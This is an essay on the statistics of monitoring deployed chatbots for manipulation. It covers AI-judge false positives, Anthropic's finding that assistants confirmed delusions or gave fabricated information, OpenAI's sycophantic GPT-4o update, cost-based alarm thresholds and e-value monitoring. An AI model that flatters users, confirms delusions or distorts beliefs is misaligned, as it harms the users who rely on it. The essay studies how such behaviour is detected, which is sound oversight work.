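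A statistically significant correlation is even weaker support. *CogManip* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.459 between human and AI manipulation scores for 1,680 dialogues and calls it strong evidence of consistency. The sample is large enough to rule out a correlation of zero, but at 0.459 the AI's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores.

### What Anthropic's 0.076% measures

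The most useful figure for a base rate comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the user's beliefs, values or decisions, such as purely technical requests, and kept about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" on several scales. It found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the original 1.5 million. This rating covers cases where the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. In one group of conversations, the assistant repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that they were being stalked or persecuted.

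A user may read a false confirmation and not believe it, so the team also used a classifier to look for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. It found them in 0.048% of conversations. The team looked for these signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing this figure by the 0.076% for severe cases does not give the share of severe cases that did harm. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate of distortion is probably higher than 0.048%, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so. False flags, however, would make the measured rate too high, and the team had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the classifier against.

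To validate the severity ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The team included many conversations that looked severe, since a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. This sample helps test whether the model recognises severe cases, but it is of little use for measuring how often the model rates an ordinary conversation as severe.

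A classifier can always be within one level of the correct severity and still raise many false flags. Suppose that, of a million conversations, 400 are severe and 360 are moderate, and a classifier labels all 760 severe. It is never off by more than one level, but 47% of its severe flags are false.

Fifty conversations are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. If a detector makes no false flags in a random sample of harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, which is 6% for 50 conversations. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, reviewers would need about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

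The flag rate puts a tighter limit on the rate of false accusations. Claude Opus 4.5 rated only 0.076% of the conversations severe, so it cannot have wrongly given that rating to much more than 0.076% of the harmless ones. But harmless conversations are so numerous that even this error rate could account for every flag. I doubt that most of the flags were wrong, because the summaries of the flagged conversations are so extreme, although a language model wrote those summaries too. If people read a random 200 of the 1,140 flagged conversations, they could measure the share of flags that were correct to within about seven percentage points. However, to protect privacy, Anthropic ran this analysis without anyone reading the raw conversations.

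### One million conversations

Suppose that 0.076% of a million conversations are manipulative, and that a detector has the error rates of DeepMind's judge on clear cases. This combination is only illustrative, because DeepMind's judge checks single replies about public policy for manipulative cues, while Anthropic's 0.076% is the share of whole conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, with or without manipulation.

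The detector flags 713 of the 760 manipulative conversations and about 45,700 of the 999,240 harmless ones, so only about 1.5% of its flags are correct. Perfect recall would raise that to 1.6%. In the table, recall stays at 93.8% while the false positive rate changes.

| False positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 45,700 | 1.5% |
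| 1% | 10,000 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 88% |

Pinterest faces the same problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are of rule-breaking content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. They therefore write the detector's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

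A false positive rate of 4.6% is probably too high for ordinary replies. DeepMind's judge flagged only 1.9% of replies when the model had no persuasive goal, so its false positive rate on those replies can't have been much higher. Even at 1.9%, fewer than 4% of the flags in our example would be correct. The false positive rate could be higher for whole conversations than for single replies, because the judge has ten chances to make a mistake in a conversation with ten replies.

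The base rate varies by subject, which changes how often a flag is right. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. At a base rate of 8%, our detector's flags would be right 64% of the time, even with a false positive rate of 4.6%. A deployer can therefore make the same detector's flags much more reliable by using it only where manipulation is more likely, but will then learn nothing about the conversations it leaves out.

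### A second opinion

Checking every flagged conversation again can also improve precision. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms about 669 of the 713 true flags and only about 2,090 of the 45,700 false ones. About 24% of the conversations flagged twice are manipulative, and a third independent check would raise this to 87%.

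Two language models trained on similar text and reading the same transcript are unlikely to make independent errors. If one mistakes a novelist's manipulative character for real manipulation, the other probably will too. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false flags, about 22,800 false flags remain, and only about 3% of the conversations flagged by both are manipulative.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, used two AI judges to check replies for sycophancy. The researchers reviewed a random 100 cases on which the judges agreed, and found ten in which both had missed a reply that the researchers considered sycophantic. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't confirm that they are right. The researchers also reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed, and found sycophancy in 520. Counting only the replies that both judges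 flagged would have missed all 520.

A second check is worth more if it uses different evidence, such as the fund's published terms when a reply states a deadline.

### Correcting the count

A deployer can estimate how many conversations are manipulative without knowing which flags are false. The share that a detector flags, *p*, is made up of the manipulative conversations it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *θ* is the true share of manipulative conversations, then

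*p* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*), which rearranges to *θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also recommend reporting a margin of error that includes uncertainty about both the detector's error rates and the share of cases it flags.

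The correction works well for common behaviour. If our detector flags 30% of conversations, the corrected figure is about 28.5%, and it barely changes if the false positive rate is 4.5% or 4.7% instead of 4.6%. In one example with a much less accurate judge, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-labelled cases to get a margin of error of five percentage points.

The correction can be useless when manipulation is rare. In the million-conversation example, the detector flags 4.64% of conversations, and the formula correctly returns 0.076% if we use the exact false positive rate of 4.57%. If we use 4.5% instead, the estimate doubles to 0.16%, and if we use 4.7%, it falls below zero. People would have to label about 170,000 harmless conversations to know the false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that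 the formula also becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false positive rate, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

Comparing two releases is easier. If the detector has the same error rates on both, the false positives cancel out, and the rise in manipulation is the rise in the flag rate divided by (*r* − *f*). For example, if the new release raises the flag rate from 4.64% to 4.74%, the 1,000 extra flags per million conversations imply about 1,120 more manipulative conversations, even if nobody knows how many there were before. The comparison fails if the new release attracts different users or writes in a style that changes the detector's error rates. Pinterest guards against this kind of error by sending a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers. When its measured rate jumps, it also reruns the detector on the same items and has experts check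 the ones that affect the result most.

### Reading what the detector did not flag

If people review only flagged conversations, they can measure the detector's precision but can't learn what it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in agents that handle customer transactions, and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. With recall that low, a set with no flags can still contain many faults, and only human review can show how many.

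A detector can have the same weakness even when it usually agrees with human judges. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of AI judges looked for faulty items in a grammar test. The panel agreed with the human majority about 95% of the time, but it flagged only 1.7% of the items when 5.5% were faulty. Even if every flagged item was faulty, the panel missed more than two-thirds of the faulty items.

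Anthropic's figure depends on unflagged conversations too, because the small model discarded about 93% of the sample before Claude Opus 4.5 rated anything. When Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 other conversations, the small model discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. No person labelled these conversations, so the test could not count cases that both models missed.

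A simple random sample of unflagged conversations can help estimate how much manipulation a detector misses, but it has to be large. In our example, the detector misses 47 manipulative conversations among about 954,000 that it does not flag. Reviewers who read a random 5,000 of these would probably find none. They could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 0.06% are manipulative, or up to 570 missed cases. They could not tell whether the detector's recall was 94% or as low as 55%.

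Reviewers can do better by reading more of the conversations that look risky and adjusting for it afterwards. They might read one in ten of the unflagged conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, and one in a thousand of the rest. Each manipulative conversation in the first group then counts as ten, and each one in the second counts as 1,000. Dobi and colleagues use a more elaborate version that gives every item some chance of selection, however safe it looks. For three kinds of content, their samples contained between six and eleven times as many violations as samples based on views alone. But a single manipulative conversation found among those that looked safe can still dominate the estimate, and the margin of error has to reflect that.

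Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, show that the approach can work for something this rare. They estimated how many of about five million Texas police crash reports mentioned a pregnant person. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. They then ran the model on about 500,000 of the remaining reports and had people check a sample of its answers. After correcting for errors, they arrived at a total of 5,467 (95% range 5,306 to 5,577), or about one report in 900. Their task was easier than finding manipulation, since people rarely disagree about whether a report mentions a pregnancy.

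Rafe and Das also had people check blind. Anyone reviewing conversations for manipulation should work blind too, with flagged and unflagged conversations mixed together, because a reviewer who knows that a detector flagged a conversation is likely to read it looking for the reason.

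## Putting a price on each error

A deployer that knows how often its detector is wrong still has to decide how sure to be before it acts. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The harm is easy to misjudge, because whoever decides usually bears only a small part of it.

### What a false accusation costs

A false accusation harms users if it gets a useful system withdrawn. If each of the hypothetical assistant's million daily conversations is worth 10 cents more to the user than the next-best option, a mistaken two-week withdrawal costs users $1.4 million. Some users lose far more than average, such as a person who relies on the assistant to deal with officials in a second language.

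The deployer loses revenue, staff time and reputation. Some of its lost revenue goes to competitors, so a regulator estimating the cost to society should not count all of it.

A false accusation can also lead developers to make honest answers vaguer. A developer that has been accused, or has seen a rival accused, can protect itself by training its assistant to avoid whatever sets off alarms. In the antibiotics example, the assistant corrected a false belief in 200 of 600 people. If a vaguer assistant corrected only 50, another 150 people would go on expecting antibiotics to cure their colds, and nobody would connect this with the accusation.

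Finally, false accusations make people believe the accuser less next time. An alarm from the safety team described earlier raised the probability of manipulation from 5% to 61%, because the team accused only 1% of harmless releases. If the team starts accusing 10% of them, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 3, and the same alarm raises the probability from 5% to only 14%. Colleagues would be right to take the team's alarms less seriously, even though some will be correct.

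### What missed manipulation costs

The cost of a miss can be estimated as the average harm per affected conversation, times the number of such conversations a day, times the number of days until somebody is likely to notice. Suppose a system has a million conversations a day, and a manipulative release affects one in a thousand of them and costs each of those users $50 on average. The harm is $50,000 a day, so a miss costs $350,000 if the next review is a week away and $5.6 million if it is 16 weeks away. Evidence that is too weak to justify an alarm when the next review is a week away may therefore be strong enough when it is months away.

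An estimate of average harm can be far too low if it leaves out rare, severe outcomes. If one affected conversation in 10,000 contributes to a death, and the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the average harm per affected conversation rises by $1,000, which is 20 times the original $50. Irreversible harm is also a reason to act sooner, because a deployer can restore a release it withdrew by mistake.

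Decision-makers tend to give more weight to the errors they get blamed for. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too slow to approve drugs because the news covers the victims of a bad drug but not those who die waiting for a good one. With manipulation, blame may push a regulator towards accusing too readily, because people who receive vaguer health advice after a false accusation will not know what they missed.

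### From two costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a release manipulates users, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a miss. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. The expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

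If *F* is 20 and *M* is 80, the deployer should act when the probability of manipulation exceeds 20%. If *F* is 80 and *M* is 20, it should wait until the probability exceeds 80%. In the dollar example, a mistaken withdrawal costs four times as much as a miss when the next review is a week away, and a quarter as much when it is 16 weeks away. Lengthening the delay from one week to 16 is therefore enough to lower the threshold from 80% to 20%.

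The rule also determines how strong the evidence must be. The odds of manipulation after seeing the evidence must exceed *F*/*M*, so with a 5% prior (odds of 1 to 19) the likelihood ratio must exceed 19 × *F*/*M*. This threshold is 4.75 with the first set of costs and 76 with the second. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, derives the same rule in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013) for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear plant.

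In the running example, the probability of manipulation given the alarm is 30%. If that is all the deployer knows and a miss is the worse error, acting has an expected loss of about 14 and doing nothing about 24, so the deployer should act. If the losses from the two errors are swapped, acting has an expected loss of about 56 and doing nothing about 6.

The next table applies both sets of costs to the 1,000 releases and the tests described earlier.

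| Policy | Missed | False accusations | Total cost if *F* = 20, *M* = 80 | Total cost if *F* = 80, *M* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 50 | 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Same test, low threshold | 2 | 342 | 7,000 | 27,400 |
| Same test, middle threshold | 10 | 95 | 2,700 | 7,800 |
| Same test, high threshold | 25 | 19 | 2,380 | 2,020 |
| Better test | 10 | 19 | 1,180 | 1,720 |

When a miss is the worse error, the high threshold still beats the middle one. Of the releases that score between the two thresholds, 15 are manipulative and 76 are harmless, so each has about a 16% chance of being manipulative, which is below the rule's 20% minimum. Alarms at the middle threshold are right 30% of the time because that average includes the stronger alarms above the high threshold. A deployer that can see a release's score should apply the rule to that score.

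When a false accusation is the worse error, the least harmful policy is never to raise an alarm, because even the better test's alarms are correct only 68% of the time, short of the required 80%.

Even correct decisions usually cost something. If withdrawing a manipulative release costs 10 because users also lose its benefits, catching it saves the deployer 70 rather than 80, and the threshold rises from 20% to 22%. *M* should also exclude harm that has already happened, since acting now can't prevent it.

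Only the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false accusation affects the threshold. Having hundreds of millions of users is therefore not enough to justify a lower threshold for a product. A miss would harm more people, but a mistaken withdrawal would also deprive more people of a useful product, and if both harms grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes a similar point about criminal trials, where high stakes make both mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions worse.

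### When the costs are only ranges

Nobody will know *F* and *M* exactly. Suppose a deployer is confident only that *F* is between 10 and 40 and *M* is between 40 and 160. The threshold could then be anywhere from 10/170 (6%) to 40/80 (50%). With a 5% prior, the required likelihood ratio is between 1.2 and 19. If the probability of manipulation given the evidence is 60%, the deployer should act wherever *F* and *M* fall in these ranges. If the probability is 3%, it should not.

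The alarm that gives a probability of 30% falls between the thresholds of 6% and 50%. A deployer that still has to decide should use its best estimate of the average of each cost. If the averages are 25 for a false accusation and 100 for missed manipulation, the threshold is 20% and the deployer should act. It should not average the two thresholds instead, because their midpoint, 28%, has no particular meaning.

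A small chance of a very large cost can greatly raise the average. If *M* is 40 in 19 cases out of 20 and 1,240 in the other, its average is 100. With *F* at 25, a deployer that used the typical value of 40 would set the threshold at 38% instead of 20% and ignore the alarm.

The deployer can also work out which uncertainty matters. At a probability of 30% and with *F* at 25, acting is worthwhile if *M* is more than about 59. The deployer therefore needs to know only whether *M* could plausibly be below 59, not whether it is 90 or 150. If that remains unclear, the deployer can choose a milder response, such as an investigation, which has a lower *F* and so needs less evidence.

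### The warning that OpenAI overrode

OpenAI faced a decision like this before its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update did well in tests and in a user trial, but some expert testers were uneasy, mostly about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of that unease alone. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

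OpenAI published no estimates of the probabilities or of the harm from each error, but invented numbers show how a vague warning can be enough to justify delaying an update. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 60% of updates with a serious behavioural fault and 20% of the rest. Their unease then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 5% chance of a fault to 14%. A delay does little harm, because users keep the old version. If a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a needless delay, an update should be held back when the chance of a fault is above 9%, so OpenAI should have waited.

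The favourable user trial should not have changed the probability that the update was sycophantic by much. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic update may be at least as likely as a good one to please trial users. The trial result therefore had a likelihood ratio for sycophancy of about 1, or slightly above.

Missing the problem put many people at risk. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to do something they badly regretted, 5,000 people would have been affected. The exposure was short because OpenAI was monitoring the update, and the problem was clear three days after the rollout began. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm, and the full rollback took about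 a day. If the company had waited a month to check, users would have had the faulty version for about six times as long.

The testers' warning is easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about half of those updates, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, and their unease would raise a 5% chance of a problem to about 6%.

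OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. This in effect lowers its threshold for blocking a launch, so it will presumably delay some good updates, and people outside the company are unlikely to hear about those delays.

### A precedent in drug trials

In drug approval, researchers have worked out in much more detail how to set a threshold based on the harm each error does. If a regulator approves a drug that doesn't work, patients suffer side effects for nothing, and if it rejects one that works, they go without treatment. The usual standard limits the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limits that would minimise expected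 harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version of the paper. They assigned no loss to correct approvals and rejections, and assumed that before the trial a drug is as likely to work as not. They then used American data on deaths and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, a difference they attributed to the better treatments already available for prostate cancer. The side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07.

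The formula *F* / (*F* + *M*) works with these scores if *F* is the harm from approving a useless drug and *M* the harm from rejecting a good one. The regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if it has more than a 9% chance of working (0.07/0.78), but a drug for prostate cancer only if the chance is above 58% (0.07/0.12). Once there were more than about 200,000 patients, their number made almost no difference to the best error limit, as with the number of users.

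Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted the harm that patients suffer during a trial. This is one reason their best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer. Someone investigating a possibly manipulative release has the same problem, because users remain exposed while the investigator gathers evidence.

The method can also be used in reverse, to work out from an existing threshold how bad a deployer considers one error relative to the other. A deployer that withdraws a release only when it is 95% sure of manipulation is acting as if a false accusation were 19 times as bad as a miss. If its managers find that ratio unreasonable, they should change the threshold.

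Drug regulators have only begun to adopt this approach. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new data with prior evidence. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that a company may use a design that isn't tied to a conventional false positive rate if the agency agrees. But in a statistics blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, Witold (2026) points out that the guidance has only one very general paragraph on weighing the consequences of the two errors, and doubts that anyone could build a trial around it. The FDA describes the guidance as non-binding and not yet for implementation.

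Severity scores for manipulation would also be harder to produce, because deployers have nothing like the medical records of deaths and disabilities.

### Deterring manipulation without chilling honest work

The cost rule is for choosing how to respond to a release that is taken as given. Kaplow objects in *Burden of Proof* that penalties also change what people do in the first place. A fine for past manipulation cannot protect the users who have already been manipulated. Its main benefit is that it deters other companies. Its main drawback, apart from the expense of running the legal system, is that it discourages companies from doing harmless things that a regulator might mistake for manipulation, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

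Suppose a regulator starts imposing fines on slightly weaker evidence. In one of Kaplow's illustrations, the expected penalty for harmful conduct rises from 100 to 110, and in another, the expected penalty for harmless conduct rises from 10 to 12. If these figures applied to AI companies, those that would gain between 100 and 110 by manipulating users would stop, and those that would gain between 10 and 12 from a harmless feature would drop it.

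If a manipulative release does 300 of harm, deterring it saves society about 195, after subtracting the roughly 105 that the company would have gained. (Anyone who thinks profits from manipulation shouldn't count can use the full 300.) Losing a harmless feature costs society about 11. If the change deters five manipulative releases and 40 harmless ones, society gains 975 and loses 440, so the regulator should make the change. If it deters 100 harmless releases instead, society loses 1,100, which is more than it gains, so the regulator should not make the change.

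This calculation never uses the probability that a particular company is guilty. In likelihood-ratio form, the regulator should impose a fine when

likelihood ratio > (*chilled* × *loss*) / (*deterred* × *gain*),

where *chilled* and *deterred* reflect how strongly harmless and harmful conduct respond to a higher chance of a penalty, and *loss* and *gain* are the social cost or benefit each time. The base rate has dropped out. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, shows with a formal model that the best threshold therefore need not match any fixed probability of guilt, whether 51% or 95%.

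Demanding stronger evidence can increase the number of false accusations. Suppose a regulator wrongly fines 2% of 950 harmless releases, or 19. It then raises its threshold, which cuts the rate to 1.5%, but the lower risk encourages companies to put out 1,600 harmless releases, so it wrongly fines 24. If penalties deterred all manipulation, every remaining fine would be a mistake, but the threshold might still be a good one.

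Kaplow acknowledges that the quantities in the rule are hard to determine. A regulator rarely knows how many companies are close to changing their plans. The objection also matters much more for fines than for withdrawals. Withdrawing a manipulative release protects the people who would have used it, so *F* / (*F* + *M*) is a sensible starting point. Because a withdrawal also influences other companies, the regulator should add to *F* the good conduct each false accusation discourages, and to *M* the manipulation each correct one deters. Much of the harm from discouraging good conduct would probably be timid answers about health, money and politics, where honest replies most often look suspicious.

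### Whether a false accusation is a wrong in itself

So far, we have counted only the consequences of a false accusation. Many people think that punishing the innocent is also wrong in itself. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". As *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* explains, nobody insists on exactly ten, and lawyers quote the line to express a general preference for mistaken acquittals over mistaken convictions. But if we take the ratio literally, *F* is ten times *M* and the threshold is 91%. With a 5% prior, the accuser would need a likelihood ratio of 190.

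Kaplow compares this with medicine, where it would be absurd to decide, without asking what the disease and the operation do, that leaving ten sick patients untreated is better than operating on one healthy person. He also cites older critics who pointed out that mistaken acquittals have innocent victims too. Adam Smith wrote that "mercy to the guilty is cruelty to the innocent", and Pierre-Simon Laplace thought courts should weigh the danger of convicting an innocent person against the danger from criminals they set free.

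Daniel Epps, a law professor, argues in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) that Blackstone's principle has side effects that could outweigh its benefits, and that none of the usual justifications for it is fully persuasive. Some critics think he exaggerates the side effects, partly because many of the political forces behind them would exist without the principle. He responds to them in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*. Public opinion may not support the principle either. Bastian reports in *Aversion to Error* that Americans regard wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally serious errors.

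The principle applies only partly to companies, even for those who accept it. Much of its appeal comes from what a conviction does to a person, who may lose their freedom and be known as a criminal. A company can't go to prison, but its employees can lose their jobs, and an accusation that names an engineer or an executive can damage that person's reputation for years. Falsely stating in public that a company manipulated its users also makes a false claim about the people who work there. These harms are reasons to demand stronger evidence before a fine or a public finding of fault. If they double *F* from 20 to 40 while *M* stays at 80, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. The same reasoning would cover the AI system itself only if it had interests that an accusation could harm, which nobody has established.

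Blackstone's principle gives a deployer little reason to hesitate before pausing its own release. Blackstone was concerned with a state that punishes an innocent person, which many people consider worse than failing to stop someone else's crime. But when a deployer misses manipulation, its own product is doing the manipulating. If manipulation is a wrong in itself, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, that also adds to *M*.

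### Missouri and the presidential rankings

An accusation can do harm even when it leads only to questions. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, accused their chatbots of giving "deeply misleading" answers when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last. The release also accused Microsoft's Copilot but didn't give its ranking. Bailey cited the state's law against deceptive business practices and promised not to let AI become "just another tool for manipulation".

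The evidence came from a test of six chatbots by MRC Free Speech America, which campaigns against what it regards as censorship by technology companies. *‘Show us the code’* (2025), published by the conservative site American Thinker, reports that most of the six ranked Trump last and one refused to answer.

Bailey argued that the rankings contradicted Trump's record, which includes moving the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. But there is no settled way to rank presidents on antisemitism, so ranking one of them last is not a clear falsehood like an invented deadline. Suppose a chatbot secretly steered against Trump by its developer would rank him last 90% of the time, and one that honestly summarised published opinion would do so 60% of the time. A last-place ranking then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 5% chance of steering to about 7%. Three such answers would raise it to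 15% if they were independent, but they aren't, because the chatbots learned from much of the same text.

A miss could do great harm, since secret political steering might affect millions of people. That could justify asking for evidence even if the probability of steering is 7%, and the evidence would be in internal records. But Bailey demanded all internal records on how the companies select, curate or censor inputs. A request for any instructions that mention particular politicians would have burdened the companies much less and tested the charge more directly.

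He also announced a conclusion before he had the records, describing the answers as "AI-generated propaganda". The easiest way for a company to avoid another such letter is to make its chatbot refuse these questions or treat the president more kindly. A company that did either would be adding political bias to its chatbot because it had been accused of bias. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called the demands a pressure campaign and said they amounted to a complaint that the companies were censoring their models too little.

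Kaplow mentions the familiar argument that criminal cases should require strong proof because this makes it harder for officials to use their powers against political opponents. He adds that the argument can be just as strong in civil cases that the government brings. When the alleged manipulation is political, *F* should therefore include the risk that later officials, of either party, will use the same low threshold against chatbots that criticise them.

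## Setting a threshold for monitoring that never stops

The cost rule gives the strength of evidence a deployer needs if it checks only once. A deployer with a million conversations a day will check every day, and each check is another chance to accuse a harmless system of manipulation.

Suppose a deployer tests each day's data separately and raises an alarm on any result that a harmless system would produce less than 5% of the time. If the system is harmless and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after *n* days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days. After a year, a false alarm is practically certain, and the deployer should expect about 18.

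Repeated testing raises the false alarm rate even when each test pools all the data collected so far, though more slowly than when each test uses only new data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 studies that compared two groups with no real difference between them. A single test at the 5% significance level, run at the end, gave a false positive in 5.1% of studies. When the researcher tested as the data came in and stopped at the first significant result, the rate was 19.5% with up to ten looks and 37.6% with up to 100. Ramdas and Wang (2025) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that most ordinary tests will eventually reject a true hypothesis if there is no limit on the number of looks.

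The deployer could divide its 5% false positive rate among 365 daily tests, allowing each about 0.014%. But it would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and none of the 5% would be left for a test on day 366.

### Betting against the claim that a system is harmless

An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a system is harmless, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against it. The bettor's wealth is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the system is harmless.

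The likelihood ratios used earlier are bets of this kind. The release test catches 80% of manipulative releases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the bettor's wealth by 80%/10%, or 8, and no alarm multiplies it by 20%/90%, or about 0.22. For a harmless release, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.22, or 1. For a manipulative one, it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.22, or about 6.4.

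To keep monitoring, the bettor stakes all current wealth on each new result, and the payoff multiplies it. Two alarms in a row turn $1 into $64, while an alarm followed by no alarm leaves $1.78. The bettor may use all earlier results to choose each bet but must place it before seeing the next result.

Each bet must also be fair given the earlier results. If a harmless release's style sets off the test in the first week, it will probably do so again in the second, and a multiplier of 8 is then far too high. The second test's risk of a false alarm must be 10% whatever the first test showed.

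The deployer raises an alarm when the running e-value reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the chance of a false accusation that it will accept over the whole life of the monitoring. The threshold is 20 for an *α* of 5% and 100 for 1%. The guarantee is Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville. If the system is harmless,

P(the running e-value ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*.

To see why, imagine 1,000 harmless systems, each with a bettor who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20. Fair bets cannot raise the bettors' expected total above $1,000. Stopping cannot raise it either, because it is equivalent to a fair bet that always multiplies wealth by 1. No bettor can go into debt, so the expected total held by those who reach $20 cannot exceed $1,000 either. Each of them holds at least $20, so at most 50 bettors, or 5%, can be expected to get there.

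This argument holds no matter when or why a bettor stops. The deployer can check every hour, quit when its budget runs out, or continue because the results look interesting, as long as it does not use future results to decide. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value checked 100 times raised a false alarm in only 2.2% of studies.

If the e-value is a likelihood ratio and the prior probability of manipulation is 5%, an alarm at a threshold of 20 has odds of 20 to 19 of being right, or about 51%, not 95%. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) distinguishes between limiting false alarms, which Ville's inequality does at any threshold, and choosing the best threshold, which depends on the costs of the errors. Under the two sets of costs in the previous section, the required likelihood ratios were 4.75 and 76. Used as alarm thresholds, these limit the probability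 of ever raising a false alarm to 21% and 1.3%.

### A bet on belief drift

To apply this to users' beliefs, the deployer needs a claim about how beliefs behave when nobody is manipulating them. Probability theory supplies one. For a person who weighs evidence correctly,

E(later belief | present belief) = present belief.

Under the martingale property, the belief a user expects to hold later equals the belief they hold now. Suppose a user is 60% sure that a fund is well run and is about to read a report on it. The user thinks there is a 60% chance that the report will raise this belief to 80% and a 40% chance that it will lower it to 30%. The expected later belief is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, use this property to find faults in forecasts of basketball games, and *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to measure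 how much language models' reasoning merely entrenches their existing beliefs.

Actual drift will average zero only if users start out calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the claims they rate at 60% are true.

Suppose the deployer asks randomly chosen users to rate a claim from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Let *D* be the change as a fraction of the scale, so that a rise of 25 points is 0.25. After each user, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

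1 + *λD*,

where *λ* is the size of the stake. If the average change is zero, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. Keeping *λ* below 1 ensures that no single answer can bankrupt the bettor. Here are six invented users with *λ* set to 0.9.

| User | Before | After | Multiplier | Running e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 65 | 1.225 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 0.910 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 50 | 90 | 1.360 | 1.52 |
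| 4 | 55 | 55 | 1.000 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 80 | 50 | 0.730 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 30 | 65 | 1.315 | 1.46 |

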